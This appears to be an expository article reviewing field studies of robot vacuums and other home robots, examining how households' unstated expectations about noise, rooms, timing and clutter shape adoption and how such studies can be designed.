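# What Field Studies of Robots in Homes Reveal About Unstated User Expectations

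## Home robots and what an instruction leaves out

A home robot is a machine that moves by itself in or around a private home to do a task or keep company. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts nearly all such machines as consumer robots. IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) limits this class to robots that a layperson can set up and run safely without professional training, so a household has to convey what it wants to the robot without an engineer's help. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of the consumer robots sold in 2024, while robots for care at home accounted for only 536 sales, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

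### Kinds of home robot

The simplest robot vacuums drive until they bump into something, then turn and drive on. The best known is the Roomba, a disk-shaped vacuum that the American company iRobot released in 2002. Its sensors keep it from falling down stairs, and many models return to a charging station on their own, but the early ones don't map the home. Most of the early field research is about the Roomba. Newer vacuums, many of which also mop, measure the rooms as they drive and build a floor plan. The plan appears in a phone app where the owner can pick rooms, set times and mark places to avoid.

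Robot lawnmowers do similar work outdoors, cutting a little at a time and often. Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, studied 24 Danish households with robots, and all 13 that owned a mower ran it at least two or three times a week. Companion robots are mainly for conversation and entertainment, and may do no housework. A wheeled robot with an arm can fetch, lift and put things away, which a vacuum cannot. Such robots are still rare in homes, and the most similar commercial products are aids for disabled people, such as arms on wheelchairs and machines that help a person eat. Humanoids, which are built roughly like people, have only just reached private buyers. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), 1X now sells one for $20,000 that is controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality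 headset.

### What an objective is

An objective is what the robot is built or told to achieve. In machine learning research, it is often a score that goes up when the machine does well. In a robot sold to consumers, the objective has several layers, and the household sets only some of them.

Engineers decide how long a robot vacuum drives before the floor counts as done, what counts as an obstacle, and when the machine stops and signals for help. The buyer may never learn of these decisions. The owner then adds settings, such as a schedule or a zone the robot must not enter. One Danish owner's vacuum ran every Monday and Friday at ten in the morning. To block off an area for some early Roombas, the owner placed a small device on the floor that sent out an infrared beam, a "wall" that the robot would not cross. With the Roborock vacuum that Schneiders and colleagues lent to three of the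 households they studied, the owner draws the wall or no-go zone on the map.

The Roborock accepts spoken requests through Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa, but even these can pass on only the commands the manufacturer supports. An objective can therefore be clear and still cover only part of what the household cares about. AI researchers have developed theories about such incomplete objectives.

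### "Vacuum the ground floor"

An instruction like "vacuum the ground floor" leaves many details unstated. A human cleaner could start without asking many questions, having lived in homes and being able to guess those details. For a robot, somebody has to decide them or leave them to chance.

The instruction leaves out the time of day. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, gave Roombas to nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, and visited them over six months. One family ran the robot on the ground floor at night, when everyone was asleep upstairs and the children could not play with it, but the noise woke the parents. After that, they switched it on during the day, before going out for a walk or into the garden.

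The instruction also leaves out how loud the robot may be, and households disagree about that. Most of the Swiss participants found the noise annoying, but a 71-year-old woman who lived alone liked it because she could hear that the robot was doing its job. Most of the Danish owners didn't want to see or hear the robot ("I absolutely don't want to see it," one said). Several thought it should adjust to the people in the room, so that they wouldn't have to pause the television or leave when it started.

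People also had concerns about their belongings and about running the robot when nobody was home. The 71-year-old feared that it would leave marks on her Persian carpets, so she let it run only in the kitchen. Another woman tried it once in her painting room and felt that it disturbed the mood. Two cats and a dog were afraid of it. Some people did not like to run it while they were out because they disliked having a machine move through their rooms unwatched. Others ran it while they were out to escape the noise, though not all of them felt comfortable doing so.

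A robot vacuum that meets a toy on the rug can drive around it, push it along, suck part of it up or stop. One Danish parent said the robot tended to pick something up from the floor of a child's room, stop, and send a notification that it was stuck, which wasted the cleaning trip. That parent never started the robot while away from home. A robot with an arm could also pick the toy up, but someone would first have to decide where the toy goes, whether the half-finished tower of bricks beside it counts as clutter, and whether the child who built the tower has a say.

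"The ground floor" doesn't specify whether the robot should clean the bathroom. In the Swiss households' cleaning diaries, 35% of sessions with ordinary vacuum cleaners were in the bathroom, compared with 2% of sessions with the robot, because people feared that wet spots would damage it. A robot that took the words literally would go in anyway. "Vacuum" also leaves open how the robot should clean. People had expected it to pass once over every spot, which a Roomba does not do, and to do a better job than their own vacuum cleaner in less time.

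### Three ways a preference stays unstated

None of these wants reached the robot as an instruction, but the reasons differ, and so do the remedies.

Some expectations are *unspoken*, meaning the user was already aware of them but did not mention them. The people who kept the robot out of the bathroom could explain why when the researchers asked. Hardly anyone would think to mention wet tiles or a stray sock when starting a robot vacuum, since a person pushing an ordinary vacuum steers around them. A well-chosen question during setup or in an interview will usually reveal an unspoken expectation.

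People notice *undiscovered* preferences only when something violates them. The parents who ran the robot at night had presumably never thought about how much noise from downstairs they could sleep through. If an app had asked whether they wanted a night-time run, they would probably have said yes. Asking in advance does little good because people are rather bad at predicting how they will use a robot. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta. Before the robot came, each household drew a plan of the home and colored in the areas where it meant to run the machine; at later visits it marked where the machine had actually run. One household that had expected the robot to replace most of its vacuuming ended up using it to clean particular spots. People can also stop noticing preferences they were once aware of. After two months,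 participants found it harder to describe what they did with the robot, and one explained that she kept no more track of it than of her refrigerator or microwave.

Finally, a preference is *blocked* when a user can put it into words, or even says it aloud, but has no way to convey it to the robot. During a Roomba's first run in a Swiss home, somebody called out to it, "But go over there then, there are still some crumbs!" The instruction was clear, but the robot had buttons, a bumper and some sensors, and no way to take in speech. Interviewing the family would not have solved this problem.

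The same want can be undiscovered, then unspoken, then blocked. Parents may not realize they want the robot to be quiet at night until its noise causes a bad night. The want is unspoken if they only grumble to each other the next morning. It is blocked if they then look for a rule such as "never while someone is asleep" and find that the robot accepts only clock times.

### Specification gaps and capability gaps

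A *specification gap* exists where the robot could have done what the user wanted but had no instruction to do so. The night-time run is an example, because the Roomba could clean that floor just as well by day, and did so once the family changed its plan. A *capability gap* exists where the robot could not have done what the user wanted even if instructed. For example, two of the Swiss homes had door sills that the robot could not get over.

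Both kinds of gap depend on what somebody wants. In one of the two homes with sills, the family felt that the sill made the robot less usable. In the other, the sill made it easy to keep the robot in the kitchen, which suited the woman who lived there, so for her there was hardly a gap. The kind of gap also depends on how one describes the want. If the parents wanted a silent cleaning run overnight, their Roomba could not provide it, and the gap is one of capability. If they wanted a clean floor and a night's sleep, running it at a different hour was enough. Anyone who sorts complaints into the two kinds has to choose between such descriptions, often based on one sentence in interview notes.

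The distinction affects what a designer should spend money on. A capability gap requires new hardware, such as larger wheels or a flatter body, or at least a franker description on the box. One Danish household had hoped its vacuum would fit under the living-room couch but found after buying it that it did not, and no change of settings could have fixed that. A specification gap can be addressed with a better default, a new setting or a question at the right moment, which a software update may be able to add to robots already in people's homes. Mistaking either gap for the other wastes effort. For example, a company might spend a year developing a quieter motor for people who would have been content if the robot started later.

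Users seldom distinguish between what a robot cannot do and what it has not been told. *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, a US National Science Foundation article about a year-long study by the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi, describes a family in an older house with many fringed rugs. The family concluded that "this robot was not designed for this kind of house". The robot may have been unable to handle fringes at all, or it may have been able to clean around the rugs if the family had had a way to mark them off.

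Better hardware tends to turn capability gaps into specification gaps. An early Roomba could not tell a sock from a chair leg, so nobody had to decide how it should treat socks. The Roborock has a camera with object recognition, and once a robot can recognize a sock, its designers have to choose what it does next. Adding an arm creates many more such choices than adding a camera. This is a good reason to think that experience with vacuums bears on more capable robots, but also a reason for caution, since people probably leave more unsaid to those robots than to a vacuum.

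### Expecting and wanting

The word "expect" can mean predict or demand, and the difference matters when a researcher asks people what they expect of a robot. Before the Roombas arrived, some of the Swiss participants expected the machine to clean corners badly, fall down stairs or bump hard into the furniture, none of which they wanted. Most participants also expected it to be bigger and quieter than it was. The noise bothered people, but the smaller size does not seem to have troubled anyone. One eight-year-old girl both expected and wanted the robot to have arms and a head. When the family switched it on, she folded her arms, looked down and went upstairs to her room.

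An *unstated expectation* combines the two senses. It is something that a user takes for granted the robot will do or avoid, but has not conveyed through any instruction or setting. Things that users want but do not predict the robot will do are easier to miss. A parent who does not believe that a robot vacuum can deal with toys will clear them away beforehand and have no complaint. Asked in a survey whether the robot had met expectations, the parent would say yes, even though they might be glad to be rid of the chore.

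An app's log doesn't record what people want from a home robot but never say. These wants become apparent when the robot violates them, when a researcher happens to ask the right question, or when somebody is seen moving a chair out of the way. The best evidence therefore comes from field studies, which look at robots in people's own homes, and especially from deployments, in which the researchers supply the robot and follow its use. These studies are small: six families in Forlizzi's case (some of whom got an ordinary stick vacuum for comparison), nine around Lausanne, 24 in Denmark and 30 around Atlanta. They were designed to study adoption, cleaning habits and automation, and none set out to count unstated wants, so anyone who needs a figure has to work it out from records collected for other purposes.

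## Designing a field study that catches what people do not say

All the field studies ask households what they want from a robot, but cleaning is a poor subject for an interview because people clean out of habit and pay little attention to how they do it. Fink and colleagues asked their Swiss participants why they kept a vacuum cleaner they used regularly somewhere as remote as the farthest corner of a closet. The answers were vague, and most were about the machine being ugly.

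People find it harder over time to describe their habits with a robot, as did the Atlanta participant who compared hers to her refrigerator. The longer Sung and colleagues continued their study, the closer they came to the lasting habits they wanted to study, but the less people could tell them about those habits.

Embarrassment and politeness distort the answers too. One Atlanta household had run its robot only a couple of times in two months. When the researchers asked why, the family said they had judged the robot unfairly and should have used it more, which did not answer the question. Other people who rarely used the robot said they had used it, but gave few details. Participants also tended to praise the Roomba, perhaps because they associated it with the researchers who had brought it. Because many unstated expectations come out only as complaints, researchers miss them when participants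 are too polite to complain.

### The core studies

Six studies supply most of the evidence. The design researchers Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo published the earliest in 2006, a four-month ethnography of the Roomba (ethnographers study people by spending time with them where they live). In 2007 Forlizzi published the study of six families in Pittsburgh and Harrisburg, in which the stick vacuum had a cleaning capacity similar to the Roomba's. Sung, Grinter and Christensen described their methods for the 30 Atlanta homes in 2009 and reported what happened there in *Domestic Robot Ecology* in 2010. The Swiss study copied the Atlanta design to see whether the results would hold in another culture. The most recent study, by Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, followed ten households in and around Oxford, England. It appeared online in December 2025 as *How home automation reshapes household time use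 and energy demand*.

| Study | Households | Robot | Duration | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forlizzi and DiSalvo, 2006 | 14 in the US, by a count that includes the 2007 study | Roomba | Four months | Ethnography |
| Forlizzi, 2007 | Six families in Pennsylvania | Roomba or stick vacuum | One year | Diaries, photos, periodic check-ins |
| Sung and colleagues | 30 around Atlanta, none with a robot appliance before | Roomba, free to keep | Six months, five visits each, 149 in all | Interviews, floor plans, ratings, checklists, drawing exercises |
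| Fink and colleagues | Nine around Lausanne, 30 people | Roomba 520 or 563, free | Six months, five visits each, 44 interviews (one family moved abroad after five months) | Interviews, home tours, diaries, ratings |
| Schneiders and colleagues | 24 in Denmark, 21 of them existing owners | Owners' vacuums and mowers; a Roborock on loan to three households | One interview per owner household; ten days and three visits for each loan | 12 remote interviews, nine home tours, three deployments |
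| Vrain and colleagues | Ten around Oxford, none with a robot vacuum before | Deebot N10, which maps rooms and mops | 30 days without the robot, 30 days with it, an interview 15 to 18 months later | Diaries, smart plugs, app logs, weekly tasks, interviews |

### What each technique can catch

In Atlanta and Lausanne, researchers interviewed each household and toured the home about a week before the robot arrived. Sung and colleagues photographed rooms and floors so that they could later see what had changed. In Lausanne, someone from the household pointed out the spots that were hard to clean. A visitor can also notice a cable or a fringed rug that the residents would not think to mention. The Danish tours took place after people had lived with a robot, and owners showed where it had trouble and what they had changed to help it. Tours cover only the rooms that residents are willing to show,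 however. One Atlanta household would not show the upstairs rooms, where it used the robot most.

For that household the researchers had to rely on the floor plan, which also showed the type of floor in each room. Participants marked the intended and actual cleaning areas in different colors, so the researchers could see where the two differed without relying on anyone to remember or admit it. The floor plan doesn't show why they differed, so it is mainly useful for deciding what to ask in the interview.

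Participants also made a collage of their ideal home robot from magazine cuttings. One woman wanted a security robot because she lived alone in an unsafe neighborhood, a concern that questions about vacuuming would be unlikely to have brought up.

The robot first ran during the next visit. The Atlanta researchers asked the whole household to be there, pets included, and gave no advice. People comment freely when a machine surprises them. In the Swiss study, someone called to the robot about the leftover crumbs during such a visit. But Fink and colleagues thought some people felt uncomfortable in front of an observer and may not have acted naturally.

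Diaries seem to work when they are short and hard to overlook. Sung and colleagues started with disposable cameras and scrapbooks, but in the first four households only one person logged anything, in their own diary, and the others forgot. The researchers then asked participants to email them whenever something unusual happened instead, and seven did. The Swiss households recorded robot use in the first two weeks and kept a diary for only ten days before each of the last two visits. For each cleaning task, they noted the time, rooms, tools, who did it, and what came just before or after. They recorded 634 tasks, including 193 with the robot and 65 with an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The Oxford households hung a printed diary somewhere visible, such as the kitchen wall, and all ten completed it.

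A diary entry like "before guests arrived" is useful because it points to something people want that no weekly schedule covers. But keeping a diary can change how people clean. Fink and colleagues suspected that their participants vacuumed more at first because they were in a study.

Repeated ratings show that something has gone wrong, but not what the problem is. The Swiss participants scored the robot from 1 to 7 at every visit. Their average usefulness score was 4.9 before they saw the robot, 5.2 after the first run and 4.2 at six months. Only 15 people gave usable ratings, and the scores for emotional attachment were meaningless because the two interviewers had explained the term differently.

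A checklist is quicker. The Atlanta card listed 11 things people were known to do with a Roomba, such as naming it, dressing it up or cleaning with it. One household ticked ten of them after two weeks and none at the last visit, not even cleaning. Since people can tick only what the researchers have thought of, a checklist is better for tracking known behavior than for finding new wants.

Some exercises drew out things that participants might have been embarrassed to say. In one, they filled in the speech bubbles of a cartoon of two friends discussing the robot, which Sung and colleagues found particularly good for drawing out criticism. In another, they looked at a photo of the Roomba and wrote down when it made sounds. Most users could name the start, stop and low-battery sounds, while others did not know that it made any, so the researchers could tell, without accusing anybody, who had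 really been using it. At the last visit, participants arranged stickers of their appliances by how pleasant and how useful each one was, and then added the robot. A 17-year-old said of this exercise that otherwise "you don't really know what you are doing".

App logs and smart plugs don't depend on anyone's memory, but in the Oxford study they had more gaps than the paper diaries. The vacuum's app logged its cleaning runs, and a plug at the charging base measured electricity use. For most households, the detailed log of individual runs covered only about two weeks. Six plugs were missing data from before the robot arrived and one from afterward, so Vrain and colleagues estimated the missing electricity use from the machines' wattage and the cleaning times in the diaries.

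Even a complete cleaning log leaves out related work such as tidying up. In one Oxford household, the time people spent cleaning the floors themselves fell from 63 minutes a week to 9. Yet one of them felt that it took as long as before, because there was more to tidy up before each robot run. Researchers needed the remark to learn about the tidying and the figure to learn how much vacuuming the robot had taken over.

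A follow-up after a year or more shows which habits lasted. For its follow-up, the Oxford study interviewed participants online for 20 to 30 minutes about the previous seven days. People can remember a week reasonably well, but asking about only one week easily misses the big clean that some households do about once a month.

Technical tests can help researchers interpret what participants say. *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem* combined tests of seven robot vacuums with an ethnographic study of nine households. If a participant says the robot "misses the corners", a researcher with such test results can check whether it can reach them, and so whether to classify the complaint under capability or specification.

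### How long to follow a household

The novelty effect is the extra interest and use that a robot gets in its first weeks. In Atlanta most households ticked "watch it for fun" after two weeks, and hardly any did at six months. Children who had excitedly switched the robot on at two weeks had stopped by two months. Use changed more between two weeks and two months than in the next four months, so Sung and colleagues recommend that such studies last at least two months. In the Swiss study, the three households that made the robot part of their routine also did so after about two months.

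Some households take longer than two months. One Atlanta household was still trying out the remote control and the scheduling function at two months, and another began to use its robot regularly only in the fifth month, after taking it to a cottage. Technical problems also increased between two and six months, so a study of reliability has to run longer than a study of routines. The two-month figure is for a robot vacuum and may not suit other machines.

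The Oxford trial indicates that a short study can mislead. During the 30 days with the robot, households cleaned their floors 32% more often than before, counting both robot runs and cleaning by people. At the follow-up, they cleaned 4% less often than before the trial. Total cleaning time, counted the same way, was 189% above its original level during the trial and 44% above it at the follow-up. One participant admitted to making "much more of an effort" during the trial to find out how good the robot was. Novelty can't explain the whole decline, because three households had stopped using the robot by the follow-up for reasons such as renovation, moving house or a malfunction.

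The Danish loans lasted ten days, entirely within the novelty period. Schneiders and colleagues could partly correct for this by comparing the newcomers with established owners. For example, the newcomers liked to watch the robot's progress from elsewhere. This could easily have been novelty, but people who had owned robots for years did it too.

The early weeks are still worth studying because people run into many of the things they had failed to mention and can still explain them. One man in the Swiss study kept coming home from work to find his robot stuck. He fixed each cause, and within a week the flat was safe for the robot. A researcher who first visited after two months would have found a contented owner and might never have heard about the problems. A study of unstated expectations therefore needs early visits to learn people's reasons and later visits to see what lasts.

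### Whom to recruit

Giving participants a free robot brings in people who would not have bought one. After six months, two of the nine Swiss households had stopped using theirs and four used it only now and then. None of those four would have bought a Roomba, but all wanted to keep the one they had. A study of paying customers would probably have missed these households.

The Danish researchers recruited through personal contacts, flyers and Facebook groups for owners of home robots. Some participants had owned robots for eight or ten years, and 13 of the 24 households used more than one. All 24 felt that the robots saved enough work to justify the new work they caused. Robots may have improved since the Swiss study, but the recruitment may also have affected this result, because people who give up on a robot presumably don't spend much time in owners' groups. Long-time owners are a good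 source on how to live with a robot, but they are poor evidence of how many people manage to do so.

Participants who are given a robot may feel that they owe the researchers some use of it. Sung and colleagues asked about this at the last visit and nobody reported any pressure, though the people asking had also supplied the robot. The Oxford households only borrowed theirs, with a prize draw for five of the robots at the end. Four of the five households that lost the draw bought the same model, which is better evidence of interest than a rating because they spent their own money.

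### Whom to ask

In 21 of the 24 Danish households, the researchers interviewed only the person who claimed main responsibility for the robot. Across all 24, they spoke to 22 men and five women. In the Swiss diaries, women ran 67% of the robot's cleaning sessions. The two studies differ in country, period and type of robot, but the contrast shows how easily a study can treat whoever answers the advertisement as "the user". That person knows the app and its settings but may not know what the noise is like for someone else in the home during a phone call.

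Fink and colleagues interviewed whole households together, which kept the conversation natural. But people also scored the robot in front of one another, including children in front of their parents, and the researchers warn that this may have biased the scores. In Atlanta, Sung and colleagues collected ratings from each adult separately, because earlier research had found that one partner may like a robot that the other refuses to use. The household filled in the checklist together, and the researchers then asked individual members about who had done what. People interviewed together correct each other, which is a clear advantage. Collecting separate ratings before a joint conversation seems best, since nobody would hear the others' opinions before giving a score.

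### How much to record

Video could catch things people do without noticing, such as pulling out a chair before every run. Neither the Atlanta nor the Swiss researchers installed cameras to record continuously. Cleaning can happen at any hour and the robot moves from room to room, so cameras would have had to cover much of the home for months. Other researchers who wanted that much detail had limited themselves to one or two homes, or moved people into a house full of sensors, where they no longer lived their ordinary lives.

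Sung and colleagues also decided not to modify the Roombas to log their own use, and they were later glad of it. When one participant reported that her robot was broken, the researchers asked her to try fixing it first because they wanted to see how people coped. She replied angrily that every household had obviously received a robot "preprogrammed to fail". The researchers explained themselves and offered help, but reassuring her would have been harder if they had modified the robot.

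Many newer vacuums have a built-in log, so participants in Oxford could send screenshots from the app. That removes the suspicion of tampering but is still intrusive, since a record of when someone runs a vacuum can also suggest when they are out. Photos that participants take themselves are less intrusive, and the Danish households supplied more than 220. But people choose what to photograph, and they are unlikely to choose something they have stopped noticing.

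### What these designs cannot show

The participants were few, and they were volunteers. Fink and colleagues deliberately avoided households with no interest in a robot. In Atlanta, nearly half of the households earned more than $100,000 a year, and almost all of the adults had been to college. Percentages from such groups are weak evidence about households in general.

Small samples can also miss a want altogether. Suppose one household in ten has a particular want, the sample is random, and the researchers always notice the want when it is there. The chance that it is absent from a sample of *n* households is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 39% for nine households and 4% for 30. Real studies do worse, because volunteers are not a random sample and researchers overlook things. If nobody in Lausanne mentioned a problem, that is hardly evidence that it is rare.

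Five of the six studies also lack a comparison group. Forlizzi's has one, but with six families it can suggest differences between a robot and an ordinary vacuum, not measure them reliably. The others compare households with their own past or don't measure change at all. If a family becomes tidier after the robot arrives, the cause may be the robot or the family's expectation that the researcher will return in two weeks.

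Even with logs, researchers still have to rely on self-report to learn why people did something. An app can record that someone stopped the robot after ten minutes, but only that person can say whether they stopped it because the floor was clean, the baby had woken up or the noise had become unbearable, and they may have forgotten by the next visit.

The largest deployments are also the oldest. The Atlanta Roombas could not map a home, so people who wanted to clean "only the hallway today" had to carry the robot there or shut a door. On a newer vacuum, this may take two taps. Newer robots can therefore meet some of the wishes found in the early studies, but they also raise issues that could not have come up then. For example, several of the Danish owners' robots had cameras, and only one household had turned down its preferred model because of the camera. The study interviewed one member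 of each household and used ten-day loans, so it could not establish whether the others had no objection to cameras or had not yet thought about them.

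## Comparing what people expected with how they used the robot

Before their Roombas arrived, all 30 Atlanta households colored in their entire indoor area as the place where they would run the robot. One household marked all three floors and left out only the garage, which it did not count as indoors. Six months later, Sung and colleagues found that this household ran the robot only in busy places such as the living room and the kitchen. Many others had also stopped running the robot through the whole home and instead ran it in one room at a time, picking a different room for the next run.

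Either plan alone would mislead a designer. The first suggests that people want every room cleaned equally, and the second that they don't care about the bedrooms. With both plans, a researcher can ask about each room that was colored in on the first but not the second. People used the robot in fewer rooms than they expected partly because these Roombas could not map a home and people had to divide it up for them. But a household that has to pick a few rooms also reveals which floors matter most to it, a ranking nobody had mentioned when coloring in every room. A robot that can map the home still needs that ranking. Sung and colleagues recommended that robots map the whole home by default and let the user choose between cleaning all of it and cleaning a particular area.

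The first plan is weak evidence of what people wanted, because they could color in another room, such as the guest room, without having to weigh the benefit of cleaning it against the noise, the wait or the cables on its floor.

The households did mention some of the conditions in the early interviews. They expected to go from vacuuming about once a week to every day, with hardly any work of their own. One man said he would rather not use a robot at all if he had to clear wires off the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs because he had to pick up clutter each time. Another household liked how well the Roomba cleaned but gave up on it after five months of frequent breakdowns. People expected the robot to be durable because it was replacing a vacuum cleaner, and some had kept their vacuum cleaners for more than ten years.

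A company that surveyed its buyers on the first day would have seen little sign of these problems and concluded that the robot had exceeded expectations. Right after the first run, the adults' overall impression of the robot rose from 4.58 to 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their rating of its intelligence rose from 3.6 to 4.04. Their rating of its usefulness rose from 4.93 to 5.19, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

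### The ordinary vacuum cleaner as a standard

The Swiss participants judged the robot against their ordinary vacuum cleaner, so they hoped it would clean in a single pass and get better results in less time. Vacuuming by hand usually took them 20 to 30 minutes. Among the robot runs with usable times in the diaries, a third lasted 15 minutes or less. Fink and colleagues explain that these runs were short because people tended to switch the robot off instead of letting it finish and return to its dock.

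A Roomba of that generation covers a floor by crossing it repeatedly in different directions, so a run that ends early misses patches. People's expectations about how long cleaning should take may therefore have caused some of their disappointment with how well the robot cleaned. In *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?*, an article about the same nine homes, Bauwens and Fink (2012) suggested that buyers should learn how long the robot normally needs for a given floor area.

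Owners of newer robots seem to let them finish cleaning. *Beyond Vacuuming* (Shiokawa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 owners and found that the average cleaning cycle took an hour and 47 minutes, and that 40% of owners ran the robot daily. Nearly half ran it between seven and eleven in the morning, and nobody reported a run between midnight and six. Most of them worked from home at least part of the time, so a morning run did not necessarily mean an empty home. Few people would think to list "no cleaning at night" as a requirement, but records of use can reveal it, and a manufacturer could safely make it the default.

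The Swiss households had also meant to use the robot everywhere, but they kept it almost entirely out of the bathroom because they feared water damage. Only 2% of its sessions took place there, or about four sessions across nine homes. The robot did relatively more of its work in the kitchen (35% of sessions, against 17% for the ordinary vacuum) and the living room (28% against 10%). The bathroom accounted for 35% of ordinary vacuuming, but most of the diaries cover weeks when the robot was already in the home. Once a robot has done the kitchen, the bathroom makes up a larger share of the vacuuming that remains. The bathroom's 35% share therefore probably overstates how much people favored it before they had the robot, but this doesn't affect the finding that they kept the robot out of it.

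Other limits concerned how a room looked or felt rather than damage. The woman who found that the robot disturbed the mood of her painting room said that "something as artificial as a robot" did not fit the decor. Families also did not want the dock in the living room, where they received guests. One mother said that a vacuum cleaner beside the dining table "looks too much like work!" In Atlanta, some people hid the dock behind a couch or in an unused room and then forgot about the robot. They eventually looked for a discreet place that they still passed every day, such as under a table by the front door.

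These wants concern the robot when it is idle, which is most of the day. Neither an objective that rewards only clean floors nor a questionnaire about cleaning captures them.

### Who kept the robot, and who stopped

Two weeks after delivery, Bauwens and Fink could sort the Swiss households into three that adopted the robot, four that used it occasionally and two that stopped using it. No household changed groups afterward. The grouping slightly overstates continued use, because it counts the 71-year-old woman as an occasional user even though she stopped using the robot after about three months and kept it because she liked it.

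Before they had seen the robot, people in the two households that later stopped using it gave it the highest scores for overall impression, averaging 5.7 out of 7. People in the households that went on to adopt it gave the lowest, averaging 4.5. Fink and colleagues suggest that people with the highest hopes were disappointed, while those who expected less were pleasantly surprised.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak, since only a few of the 15 people with usable ratings could have come from those two households. Men also expected more than women (5.7 against 4.8), and one of the two households was a father and three sons. This father had a background in robotics and, in the researchers' view, more realistic expectations than the other participants, so naive expectations are unlikely to explain why his household stopped using the robot. Low expectations did not always lead to a pleasant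 surprise either. One father said on the first day that the robot would never match an ordinary vacuum because it had fewer watts, and his family never really adopted it.

How much a household cleaned before getting the robot didn't reliably predict how much it used the robot either. A single man who had vacuumed about once a month, when his phone reminded him, ran the robot every day. A family that vacuumed daily tried the robot a few times and then refused to use it.

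The three households that adopted the robot could each name a chore it had taken over. One mother no longer swept under the kitchen table three times a day. Another used her ordinary vacuum once a week instead of three or four times, and the single man stopped using his altogether. Someone in a household that stopped using the robot cleaned faster and better by hand, and told Bauwens and Fink, "I lose time when I'm using Roomba."

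People could operate the robot, but most found that it changed little, so difficulty of use does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The average ease-of-use score stayed above 6 from the first run onward, while the score for the robot's impact on the household fell from 4.2 after the first run to 2.8 at six months.

Studies of companion robots have had similar findings. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, placed 70 robots in homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to learn why people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, but needs a relevant function for them to keep using it. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports a related shift. Before adoption, people thought mainly about control, drawing on their experience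 with other technology to imagine having a robot. Afterward, usefulness, enjoyment, attractiveness and the robot's social presence mattered more. If this holds for other home robots, people interviewed before delivery will talk much more about whether they can manage the robot than about what will later determine whether they keep using it.

"Function" is harder to define for a companion robot than for a robot vacuum. An owner can see whether a vacuum has cleaned the floor, but may never have decided what a companion robot is for. An owner who complains that the companion is no use still hasn't said what they wanted from it.

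### Families in Peru and South Korea

The link between high hopes and disappointment in the Swiss study also appeared in one of the eight families in *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users* (2017). Montalván, Shin and colleagues followed four families in Lima and four in Daejeon, South Korea, for six months. None had used a robot vacuum before. Each received a Samsung Powerbot, which maps the home with a camera and goes to clean a spot when the user points a light beam at it.

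One Korean family wanted something like a pet dog that could also vacuum. At the time, a television advertisement showed the Powerbot turning into a humanlike figure. The family named the robot Kobot, after their surname, and the children played with it. After four months they wanted to go back to an ordinary vacuum cleaner. By then they had also moved house, and the mother, who was pregnant, wanted the floors cleaner than the robot could get them. Two months later they decided to keep using it. Another Korean family, in which both parents were engineers, expected little and did not become dissatisfied in the same way.

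The Peruvian families complicate this account because all four remained satisfied, even though robot vacuums were rare in Peru and the families' enthusiasm peaked higher on average than the Koreans' did. The kind of hope people have may matter more than its strength, since a robot vacuum can satisfy someone who hopes for impressive technology but not someone who hopes for something like a dog.

Three of the four Korean families treated the robot as if it had a mind, talking to it and thanking it, but the Peruvian families did not. In Peru, more family members came to share the cleaning, while in Korea mothers became the main users. Montalván and colleagues relate such differences to national culture. However, they deliberately recruited Korean families who lived in apartments without pets and Peruvian families who lived in houses with pets, and they think the pets are the most likely reason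 the Peruvians talked less to the robot. Two of the Peruvian families also employed maids. Four families per country are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of housing, pets and paid help.

The same caution applies to comparing Atlanta with Lausanne. Thirteen of the 30 Atlanta households named their Roomba within two weeks, while only one of the nine Swiss households ever did. This noticeable difference in how people treated the robot is not evidence that they wanted different cleaning results.

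Families in Peru and Korea used the robot more in summer than in winter, partly because of the humid heat and partly because some put mats on the floor in winter. A schedule that suits July may therefore be wrong by January, and a study of two or three months would miss the change. The families' standards of cleanliness also rose without their noticing. Many realized how clean their homes had become only when they used the robot less for a while and saw the dirt return. If the researchers had asked them beforehand how clean the floor should be, they would have described a lower standard than the one they later held.

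### Why the Danish owners were happier

Every Danish household thought the robot was worth the extra work. Schneiders and colleagues report that 22 of the 23 households with an indoor robot vacuumed more often than before, and that about half had stopped vacuuming by hand. In Lausanne, only three of nine households had a similar experience. Recruitment through owners' groups may explain part of the difference, but each Danish household also had access to a model from 2017 or later, with an app and other connections that the Swiss Roombas lacked.

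People who received a newer robot without choosing to buy one can help separate the two explanations. The three Danish households that borrowed a robot were in this position. One was already looking for a new apartment and changed its search after living with the robot, though it was still within the novelty period.

The families in Peru and Korea make a better test because both they and the Swiss households volunteered and got the robot for free. After four months, seven of the eight families wanted to keep using it and said they would buy another if it broke. At most three of the nine Swiss households would have bought one. If the two groups had been equally willing to buy, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Better robots are a plausible reason for the difference, but the researchers had also picked the Peruvian and Korean families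 they thought best suited to the study.

The Oxford households also tried a newer robot as beginners. Nine of the ten owned one after the trial, and six still used it 15 to 18 months later. That is a higher share than in Lausanne, at a much later follow-up, but well short of the unanimous Danish result.

Fifteen of the Danish households had owned a home robot for at least 18 months, and none had given up using it. If one owner in three gives up within that time, as in Oxford, there is only about a 1 in 440 chance that 15 randomly chosen people who acquired a robot that long ago would all still be using it. The Oxford rate comes from very few households and may be too high. If only one owner in ten gives up, the chance rises to 21%, and the Danish result is no longer surprising.

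Both explanations therefore seem to be true. Newer robots satisfy more of the people who try them, and the Danish study still left out most of the people they don't satisfy. The samples are too small to tell how much each explanation contributes. For somebody writing an objective, the Danish households are a good source for what people still want once a robot works fairly well. The Swiss and Oxford households that stopped using their robots are more likely to reveal which unmet wants make people give up.

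### Was saving time ever the whole objective?

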